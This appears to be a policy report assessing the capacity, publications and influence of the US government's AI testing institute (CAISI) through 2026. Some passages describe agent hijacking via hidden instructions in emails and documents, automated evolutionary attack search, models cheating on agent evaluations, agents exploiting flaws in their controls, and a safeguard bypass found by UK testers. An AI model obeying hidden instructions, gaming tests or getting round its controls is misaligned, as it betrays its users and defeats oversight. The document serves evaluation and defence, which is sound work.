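On 5 May 2026 the institute announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These brought the number of developers with publicly known agreements to five, up from two in August 2024. Meta, whose Llama model the institute tested in 2024, was not among the five. The institute had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

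The terms also helped with testing. NIST said that developers often gave the institute versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards. Testers need these versions because, if a model refuses every dangerous request, they learn little about what it could do for someone who got past its refusals. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, although Lutnick's 2025 statement had mentioned only unclassified evaluations. Staff who can use classified information can test a model against real weaknesses and attack methods that the government would not put in a public question set.

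According to the announcement, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Its first published test covered a model from October 2024, so 40 evaluations by May 2026 would be about two a month. That is a lot for an office of about 25 people, but NIST didn't define "evaluation" and may have counted several tests of the same model separately.

The Commerce Department deleted the web page later in May, but its text survives in a copy that a press-release service distributed. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) summarized the same terms the day after the announcement.

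The agreements probably remain in force. Deleting a page doesn't cancel them, and none of the parties seems to have announced that one had ended. In July, two people familiar with the institute told Transformer that it was still testing leading companies' models. But the agreements are voluntary, so a company could stop handing over models without telling the public, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

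Outside partners also give the institute access to more tests than its own staff could write. The March slides list research agreements with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and with RAND, SecureBio, Scale AI and several universities. These agreements give the institute access to private benchmarks, which are sets of unpublished test questions that models are less likely to have seen in training. Scale published the first benchmark from its partnership, DualChem, in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). It is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. Such partnerships help a small office cover more subjects, but it still needs its own or borrowed chemists to judge whether a partner's chemistry test is any good.

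### Working methods

The institute's methods seem to have improved. In the months before Kelly left, its staff built a copy of Google's office software, filled with thousands of realistic AI-generated files, to study agent hijacking. In this attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document, and an AI agent that reads it obeys the attacker instead of its user.

By March 2026 the institute also had an automated system for finding such attacks. It uses evolutionary search, which tries many attacks, keeps the most successful, alters them and tries again. The system measures the effort needed to break a model, which is a better measure than the share of a fixed list of attacks that the model resists, because a real attacker who fails will change tactics. For this reason, NIST said, standard security benchmarks often make models look safer than they are. The institute also used the system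 to compare American and Chinese models, and found the Chinese ones much easier to exploit.

These tools suggest that the institute kept people who can design tests as well as run them. But the systems it tests have become harder to evaluate. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test whether AI agents act safely in the real world. A tester who only checks whether an agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Someone has to review every step, as government experts did with transcripts of o1's hacking attempts, and agents now take many more steps. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether the model failed or the question was faulty. The institute could therefore have better methods than in 2024 and still examine a smaller part of what a new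 model can do.

| Component | Early 2025 or before | Latest evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 20 to 25 people at the summer 2024 retreat | Roughly 18 to 33, estimated from NIST's 2026 positions and IFP's costs | Unknown, probably little changed |
| Money | $10 million a year, plus the start of a $10 million loan | $10 million for 2026, plus the rest of the loan (FedScoop, July 2026; IFP, spring 2026) | Kept, though the loan is running out |
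| Computing | Not public | Not public | Unknown |
| Access to models | Public agreements with two developers | Agreements with five developers (NIST, May 2026) | Increased |
| Working methods | Tests of models as agents, with expert review | Automated search for attacks on agents (NIST, March 2026) | Increased |

### Seventeen more tasks

The main change after the renaming was to the institute's workload. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released on 23 July, recommended more than 90 actions to federal agencies and was the source of the institute's seventeen new tasks. One is to study whether advanced Chinese models repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and to publish the results where appropriate. Others include building and updating evaluations for national security, helping other agencies run their own tests, and contributing to security standards for AI data centers.

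With 22 employees, the institute would have about three tasks for every four people, and with 33 it would have about one for every two. Fewer people would actually be available for those tasks, because some employees run the office. IFP assumes six to ten technical staff for each support worker, so an office of 22 would have about 19 or 20 technical people, little more than one per task. They would also have to test new models from five companies. A single specialist can write a guideline, but building a good test of biological capabilities takes expertise in biology, engineering and performance measurement, which one person rarely has.

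IFP's two budgets are a more useful comparison than the average. On IFP's assumptions, an "equipped" institute with $84 million would have about 185 people, and a "limited" one with $26 million would have about 57. Even with the loan, the actual institute had less money than the limited version needs.

IFP also lists work that a limited institute would have to neglect, including hackathons, joint work with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and much of its contact with the intelligence agencies. The plan also calls for AI to be included in the methods and equipment of the teams that respond to cyberattacks and other emergencies, a task that involves the institute and the AI and cybersecurity industries (ANSI, 2025). IFP thinks that even with $26 million the institute couldn't incorporate AI incidents into industry standards.

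There are some signs that NIST has put off part of this work. Eight months after the plan came out, the institute was already evaluating Chinese models, but NIST still described its work on data center security as a "planned approach" that would start with a workshop, and it had not yet issued guidelines on the security of AI agents. The institute may have been setting sensible priorities, since the plan's recommendations aren't binding. A new data center standard would also take time regardless of staffing, because NIST has to consult the companies that build data centers.

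### The comparison with the UK institute

Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had "almost six times" the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. In November the Associated Press reported a larger funding gap, with the British budget about eight times the American one.

Much of the gap between the ratios comes from the American figure. Transformer counts $15 million, including half of the loan, while the Associated Press counts only the $10 million appropriation. The implied British budgets are fairly similar: just under $90 million from Transformer's ratio of almost six, and $80 million from the Associated Press's ratio of eight. The table compares both American figures with each implied budget and with the £50 million (about $65 million) that Gregory Allen of CSIS gave for the UK institute in 2024.

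| US funding counted | UK budget implied by Transformer (just under $90 million) | UK budget implied by the Associated Press ($80 million) | Allen's 2024 figure ($65 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million, with the loan | Almost 6 times | 5.3 times | 4.3 times |
| $10 million, without it | Almost 9 times | 8 times | 6.5 times |

When the two 2026 accounts are compared using the same American figure, their ratios differ by about an eighth, and Transformer's is the larger. At the exchange rate Allen used, they imply a British budget of between £62 million and £69 million a year, which is more than his figure. Either the UK institute's budget has grown by a quarter or more since 2024 or the accounts count different things. IFP's statement that its $84 million estimate is "on par with peer organizations" fits the higher figures.

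The $15 million is the better figure for comparing what the two institutes could do in 2026, because the American institute could spend the loan. After the loan runs out, the ratio of eight or nine will be more accurate unless Congress provides more money. The $27 million that the administration requested for 2027 would reduce the ratio to about three.

IFP finds a much larger gap by comparing shares of government budgets. If the United States spent the same share of its budget on its institute as Britain spends on its own, the institute would receive $850 million a year. This gives some indication of the two governments' priorities but little of their evaluation capacity, because testing a model doesn't cost more in a larger country.

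The staff ratio is harder to check because Transformer doesn't give the numbers behind it. If the American institute has 22 to 33 people, the UK institute would have more than 66 to 99. That is plausible because Allen described its technical staff as "dozens" in 2024. By Transformer's figures, the UK institute also has nearly twice as much money per employee, which it could use for computing, outside research or higher pay.

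Transformer gives one indication that the difference affects results. The safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by the American one. In September 2025, both companies had described improvements based on the two institutes' joint work. But the American institute's agreements allow it to share results confidentially, so it may have reported problems that the companies didn't mention or credit. The documents are therefore weak evidence that it found nothing, though they suggest that the UK institute is now the more visible partner.

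### Capacity without influence

The ability to test models well does not guarantee influence over government decisions. In mid-2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed and then approved GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, the institute was only peripherally involved, even though its parent, the Commerce Department, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models.

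The institute seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the model went offline, and Chris Fall, the institute's director at the time, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But Politico did not name Fall among the officials weighing in on Mythos, who included Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Lutnick and several White House aides. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

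The institute's findings may have influenced these officials through Fall's briefings or through Lutnick, since Transformer's account of who mattered relies largely on other outlets' reporting about private meetings. But there is no public sign that an institute test changed any decision. A larger staff might not have helped, because the decision seems to have depended on who had influence with the president.

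The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, but Transformer points to its links with the rest of government as a source of its greater influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and its interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British communications intelligence agency. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre. The American institute has comparable contacts among specialists through the task force it chairs, but it had nobody in a position like Leung's.

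The administration may be trying to change this. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, citing The Information, said in October 2026 that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Kratsios. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leadership needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

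The same report says that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the institute about six months earlier, around the time of the Burns affair. If so, one of them was also among those deciding what to do about Mythos, which makes it harder to believe that the institute's findings never reached the discussion. Kratsios may also have been helping to run the institute when he told Congress in July that it needed more resources.

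Moving the three officials could give the institute more influence while reducing its capacity. Three people are 9% to 14% of a staff of 22 to 33, and these three are senior. The loss would be small if they kept supervising the tests from the White House, but larger if their new jobs were mainly about policy.

Private testing could also make the institute less important. OpenAI and Anthropic have been promoting the work of independent evaluation firms, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in the Associated Press story what role that leaves for government testing. The institute's best role is probably to do what private firms can't easily do, such as testing with classified information and with experts from the intelligence agencies. Its 2026 agreements provide for that work, but the work still depends on the companies' consent and on officials' willingness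 to use the results.

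## What did the institute publish before and after the losses, and do its publications show what was lost?

The institute published almost nothing between late January and September 2025, and then published more than it had before the losses. This timing reveals little about what it lost, because the quiet period began before NIST dismissed anyone, and the busiest half-year was the first half of 2026, when the institute seems to have had no director until April. The subjects did change. Every full model evaluation since December 2024 that is listed on NIST's pages has been of a Chinese model.

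### The list

None of NIST's pages gives a complete record of the institute's publications, so the counts here are minimums. In mid-November 2026, NIST's AI news page left out the institute's July assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. On 24 November, the institute's own page still listed that assessment as its latest news, although the institute had published at least two more items since. Most entries on the AI news page have no date, so some dates below come from the order of the entries or from other documents.

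The table starts in October 2024, so it omits the draft guidance on misuse that NIST released that July. It also leaves out agreements, job notices and requests for information, such as the Federal Register notice of 8 January 2026 in which CAISI (2026) asked how to secure AI agents. Each item has one type. An evaluation run with the UK institute counts as an evaluation, and "joint work" covers items whose main purpose was collaboration.

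| Date | Publication | Type | Known partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Evaluation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Model evaluation | UK institute |
| Late 2024 | Practice test of Llama 3.1 405B | Joint work | UK and Singaporean institutes |
| 18 December 2024 | Evaluation of o1 | Model evaluation | UK institute |
| 17 January 2025 | Post on agent hijacking | Testing methods | — |
| September 2025 | Security work with US developers | Joint work | OpenAI, Anthropic, UK institute |
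| 30 September 2025 | Evaluation of DeepSeek models | Model evaluation | — |
| December 2025 | Post on cheating in agent evaluations | Testing methods | — |
| About December 2025 | Post on measurement science | Testing methods | — |
| By 4 February 2026 | AI 800-2, draft practices for benchmark tests | Guidance | — |
| 13 February 2026 | Key practices for evaluations | Joint work | International network of institutes |
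| February to April 2026 | AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluations | Testing methods | Institute's share unclear |
| February to April 2026 | AI 800-4, on monitoring AI after release | Guidance | Institute's share unclear |
| Early 2026 | Post on a red-teaming competition | Testing methods | — |
| First half of 2026 | Follow-up post on cheating and transcripts | Testing methods | — |
| 1 May 2026 | Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Model evaluation | — |
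| 17 July 2026 | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Model evaluation | — |
| 23 July 2026 | Assessment of Kimi K3 | Model evaluation | UK institute |
| 16 October 2026 | Practices for incidents in training and testing | Guidance | NSA, CISA |
| 2 November 2026 | IR 8621, a workshop report | Joint work | Other parts of NIST |

NIST's one-line entries for AI 800-3 and AI 800-4 do not name the institute. The institute probably contributed to both, because they belong to the same numbered series as AI 800-2, which it wrote.

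| Period | Model evaluations | Testing methods | Guidance | Joint work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| First half of 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| First half of 2026 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| July to 24 November 2026 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The first row covers three months, and the last covers just under five. If the institute had no part in AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, its total for the first half of 2026 falls to five, which is still the highest.

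The bylines on NIST's website can also mislead anyone repeating this count. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* appeared on 17 January 2025, credited to the technical staff of the US AI Safety Institute. NIST has since changed the byline to CAISI, so a count by institute name would credit the renamed office with work finished while Biden was president.

### What the main items found

When the staff repeated their attacks on AI agents several times for the hijacking post, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, according to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*. Trying each attack only once therefore understates the danger.

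CyberScoop reported that, according to OpenAI, the security work of September 2025 had yielded insights into two new vulnerabilities. The evaluation comparing several DeepSeek models with American ones came out on September 30. The administration had ordered it, according to MeriTalk, and the American models came out ahead. In a later post, NIST recalled that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to hijacking than the leading American ones.

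The institute's next few publications were mostly about how to test. In December 2025, CAISI described how models cheat on tests of AI agents, and it followed up in 2026 with a post on the AI tools its staff use to search transcripts for cheating. Smith (2026) covered the AI 800-2 draft on 4 February in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*. The draft recommends reporting how uncertain a benchmark score is and, according to Executive Gov, advises evaluators not to claim more than a benchmark measures. AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should choose an explicit statistical model for analyzing their results. AI 800-4 summarizes workshops and a literature review.

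The institute evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) later used V4 Pro as a comparison and reported that it scored 44% on a private software test, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80%.

The GLM-5.2 assessment is 21 pages long. CAISI tested the model's capabilities on nine sets of problems, and separately tested whether attackers could hijack it and whether it refused dangerous requests. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model anyone could download when it was released in June 2026. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, an American model released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking questions but never refused to help build working attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did.

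The institute calculated the six-month figure by putting every model on one scale, where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance. The scale comes from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability at the same time. Staff can therefore compare models that took different tests, including models from before the institute changed its benchmarks.

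*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) was narrower. It tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. In the browser test, it never ran code of its own choosing, which the best models did on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

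### The reported halt

On 9 June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told the institute to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out an executive order Trump had signed on 2 June. The Journal cited unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Transformer also wrote in July that the administration had in June stopped the institute from publishing its assessments.

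The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, among the officials who gave the order. It is a weak source. It claims that the institute had published more than 40 evaluations, but NIST had said only that the institute had completed that many, and NIST's lists show four full evaluations by then.

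Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Kratsios. According to Budd (2026), the executive order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides when to share the results with AI developers and researchers.

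Budd supported a role for the NSA but asked the administration to let the institute publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help outside researchers and that the institute's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His office made the letter public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

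The institute then published assessments of two models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, within a week. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report, so the institute must have done that whole assessment after the reported order. It finished the assessment on 8 July, and NIST released it on 17 July, according to CAISI (2026). The Kimi K3 assessment followed on 23 July, and the two institutes updated it on 12 August.

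Whatever the officials ordered in June did not delay these two reports for long. The June order may have covered only models that companies submit to the government, which would exempt Chinese models that anyone can download. Officials may instead have lifted it after Budd's letter, or made exceptions. The first explanation fits best with the executive order, which sets up a classified process for the most advanced models, and with the administration's interest in comparisons with China.

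But a strict rule of secrecy about American models can't be the full explanation either, because the GLM-5.2 report gives scores for three of them. One was Mythos Preview, which earned 57% of the available points in the browser test, against 21% for GLM-5.2. CAISI tested all three with some of their safeguards switched off. The two reports on Chinese models contained more information about the hacking ability of American models than anything else the institute had published since 2024.

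The institute has not published a full evaluation of an American model since its report on o1 in December 2024. Such reports had therefore stopped 18 months before the June order, though the order may have prevented others that the institute was planning.

In November, ABC News carried an Associated Press story that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". That is true of model assessments, since NIST's pages show none after the Kimi K3 update of 12 August, but the institute had published new guidance three weeks before the story appeared. According to the story, Congress started asking about the halt in August, but Budd had asked in June. The August date may refer to a different inquiry, or to a second halt that began after the Kimi K3 report.

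The 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, gives ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that break the limits set for them. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions does not fit this definition, because the attacker instructed it. The agencies tell developers to assume, when designing controls, that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in them. They also ask companies to notify the government of incidents and share information publicly.

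The guidance drew partly on the institute's experience of testing advanced models securely, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Staff can therefore still share some of what they learn from unpublished tests as public advice, though outsiders can't check the results behind it.

The publication dates alone would not have revealed the halt. NIST released the GLM-5.2 report on 17 July 2026, 38 days after the Journal's story and 77 days after the previous evaluation on 1 May. Without the leak, those 77 days would look like the institute's shortest break between evaluations since 2024. The previous two gaps between full evaluations lasted 286 and 213 days, and both began before any reported order.

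### How long a loss can stay hidden

Reports also describe work that began months earlier, so an office can keep publishing after the people who would have written its next reports have left. Suppose an office has three teams of four people. Each team spends six months on a project, and the teams start two months apart, so the office publishes a report every two months. On 1 March, Team A publishes its report, and all four of its members leave.

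| Month | Reports if nobody leaves | Reports if Team A leaves on 1 March |
|---|---|---|
| March | Team A | Team A |
| May | Team B | Team B |
| July | Team C | Team C |
| September | Team A | None |
| November | Team B | Team B |
| January | Team C | Team C |

The office has lost a third of its staff, but its reports appear on schedule in May and July. The first missed report is in September, six months after the departures, when the office has already lost 24 person-months of work. By the end of December, it has lost 40 of the 144 person-months it would have had that year (28%), but it has published five reports instead of six, a drop of 17%.

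The delay depends on which people leave. If the four members of Team C had left on 1 March instead, two months into their project, the first gap would have come in July. The delay also depends on how managers react. If they spread all three projects across the remaining eight people, reports would come out late but none would be missing from the list.

Even the September gap might not be convincing evidence in a real office, because reports come out irregularly. If an office averages three independent reports per half-year, the count will typically vary by about $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.7$ by chance. Losing a third of the staff would lower the average from three to two, and it could take years of counting to tell that drop from ordinary variation.

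NIST lists nothing from the institute between 17 January and September 2025, then four items by the end of the year. The example suggests that if the March 2025 firings had removed a team, reports would have continued through the summer and thinned out from about September. A pause that starts at once and ends in recovery looks more like a disruption in publishing than a loss of specialists.

Such a disruption could have had many causes. In those months the institute lost its director, a new administration was reviewing its predecessor's work, and Lutnick changed the institute's name and tasks. The staff could have kept working throughout, since the DeepSeek evaluation and the security work with OpenAI and Anthropic both came out of that period. But the threat of firings may also have slowed them down, and some may have left. We can't separate these explanations using the list of publications.

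Not all of the institute's projects take six months. It finished the GLM-5.2 assessment 22 days after the model's release, so if it lost the people who run such tests, a gap in its reports might appear within weeks. Tests take much longer to build, but staff can reuse them, so if the people who build them left, reports could continue for a year or more while the questions became too easy for newer models.

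The GLM-5.2 report already shows some sign that the institute's tests are aging. All the models scored 95% or more on all three sets of mathematics problems, so those sets no longer separate strong models from weaker ones. The institute may keep them because they are cheap to run and allow comparison with older models, or because nobody has had time to write harder ones.

### Counting unlike things

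Most of the institute's testing never appears in its publications. Of the more than 40 evaluations it had completed by May 2026, it had published four in full. Its testing could therefore have halved or doubled without changing how much it published.

Some of the institute's most important testing probably leaves little public record. The government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos on 12 June 2026, after Amazon reportedly found a way to make Fable search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended the models for everyone because it could not tell American users from foreign ones. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July after building a better detection system. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Lutnick said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. The institute appears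 to have tested the model before the restrictions, but none of NIST's lists includes a report on it.

Another problem is that a blog post counts the same as a 21-page assessment on the list. The o1 report used 40 hacking puzzles, which gave a standard error of about eight percentage points. For GLM-5.2, the institute used 41 browser flaws and 285 hacking challenges. The model solved 39.3% of the challenges, and CAISI gives the standard error as 2.9 points. Each report counts as one model evaluation, but the GLM-5.2 report measures hacking ability far more precisely.

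The quality of the institute's reports is easier to judge by reading them than by counting them. The institute concluded that GLM-5.2 was significantly weaker than even Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at software engineering, although Z.ai had claimed that its coding ability was roughly between that of two more recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 75% on a public set of software problems and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, which made Z.ai's claim look almost plausible. On the institute's private software test, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

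Finding the gap of 36 points took people who could write a new test, while a much smaller team could have run the public test and reported a gap of six. The institute probably built the new test after September 2025, because it lists a different software test as the one from its first DeepSeek evaluation. It also created five of the nine sets of capability problems in the GLM-5.2 report, and three further private sets for security and safeguards. This is good evidence that test-building skill survived the losses, though it doesn't show how many people have it.

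The models the institute evaluated also changed. In late 2024 it published evaluations of unreleased American models, for which it needed the developers' consent. Its four full evaluations since then were of Chinese models, and for GLM-5.2 it downloaded the model and ran it on its own cloud servers. American companies didn't withdraw their cooperation in 2025, but the institute could have published the same number of evaluations if they had.

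The institute changed subjects mostly because it was told to. The administration ordered the first DeepSeek comparison, and in March 2026 NIST listed tracking US-China competition among the institute's focus areas. Axios reported in May, in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), that the institute had kept testing models despite earlier expectations that it would turn from AI safety to speeding up AI. The shift toward Chinese models in its publications is therefore weak evidence about the institute's skills.

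At least eight of the 19 items were shared with others, which makes it hard to tell how much of the work was the institute's own. UK AISI lists the evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Kimi K3 among its publications. The simulated network attack in the Kimi K3 report appears to be the British institute's, because Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a British test of GPT-5.5 with the same 32 steps and estimate of 20 hours for a human expert. If the American institute had lost staff before July, its British partner could have made up for some of the loss.

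The institute and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory both worked on AI incidents. Raunak and Cihon (2026), one from each office, presented *AI Incident Management* together at a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report in November as a NIST publication but does not specify how much of it the institute wrote. An international network of AI institutes released guidelines on evaluation in February, and NIST says that the institute contributed its experience to them and hosted a meeting in San Diego.

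NIST's 2027 budget request encourages people to count reports by tying the extra money to a target of eight evaluation reports. The Kimi K3 assessment, which the two institutes published a week after the model's release and called preliminary, would count as much toward that target as the full GLM-5.2 assessment. An office under pressure to reach eight could choose short reports on models that are easy to obtain. The target also leaves out the confidential testing of American models, which the administration seems to value most.

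### Credits in system cards

Some of the institute's unpublished work can be traced through system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model and what risks they found. A developer could credit the institute in a card with a finding the institute never published. According to Transformer, system cards credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities in GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, but credited the American one with none.

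The comparison is useful because both institutes test models for the same companies, and crediting one of them shows that the companies do name some outside testers. But the claim rests on Transformer's reading of two cards. The American institute may not have tested those versions of the models, or the companies may have left out its findings.

OpenAI's safety report on o1 gave no results from the institutes' tests. CyberScoop reported that in September 2025 the company described in a blog post the vulnerabilities it had fixed with the institute's help. A reader who checked only system cards would have missed that work.

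A missing credit is stronger evidence that the institute found nothing if companies usually credit its findings. Suppose, as an invented example, that before anyone reads a model's card there is an 80% chance that the institute found at least one serious flaw in the model. If the company credits such findings 90% of the time, a card without a credit lowers that chance to 29%. If the company credits them 30% of the time, the chance falls only to 74%. The real crediting rate is unknown, so nobody can say which case is closer.

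Secrecy may have lowered that rate in 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, the day of the Journal's report on the halt, and OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June. Officials had just told the institute to stop publishing and are unlikely to have wanted its findings to appear in a company's document instead. The UK institute was under no such order, and Transformer reported that its staff had found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours that April.

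The cards still suggest a problem. They credited both institutes in 2025, after the American one's layoffs, but only the UK institute in mid-2026. If the American institute declined, it probably did so after the 2025 losses. A series of cards from each company would be better evidence than two cards from one month, because it would show when the American credits stopped and whether they stopped at both companies at once. The order would be the likely cause if the credits stopped everywhere in June 2026, but lost staff or weaker tests would be more likely if they ended earlier and at different times.

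### Better records

The institute's test logs would show more than its publications do, including whether testing slowed between February and September 2025, when the institute published nothing. A useful log would give the date of each test, the version of the model, the number of tasks and attempts, and any faults that staff found and fixed. The institute runs some of its tests in Inspect, the UK institute's evaluation software, so it probably already has much of this information.

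Logs can also mislead, because an automated system can run thousands of attempts overnight, so the number of tests could rise while fewer people read the transcripts. Records of staff hours by project would help. In the example of the twelve-person office, they would show that it lost a third of its working hours in March, six months before the first missing report. They would also show whether staff were spending fewer hours building new tests but the same number running old ones.

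Hours are a poor measure of skill, because a newcomer's hour counts the same as an expert's. The best check would be for an auditor to have the institute's current staff retest a model that it tested in 2024, then compare their scores, the time they took and the faults they caught with the original records. The staff would need the old version of the model and the old tests, and they should not see the earlier results first. The institute has used a similar check on its own setup, reproducing some of Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 to rule out errors before relying on its other measurements.

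Outsiders can't do any of this without the institute's help, because many of the tests involve companies' secrets and some may be classified. GAO, Congress's audit office, would be the obvious choice. It could review the logs and staff hours in confidence and publish only totals, such as the number of models tested each quarter and the share of staff time spent on new tests. The totals would not reveal how to attack any model, and a member of Congress could ask for them without waiting for the administration to let the institute publish again.
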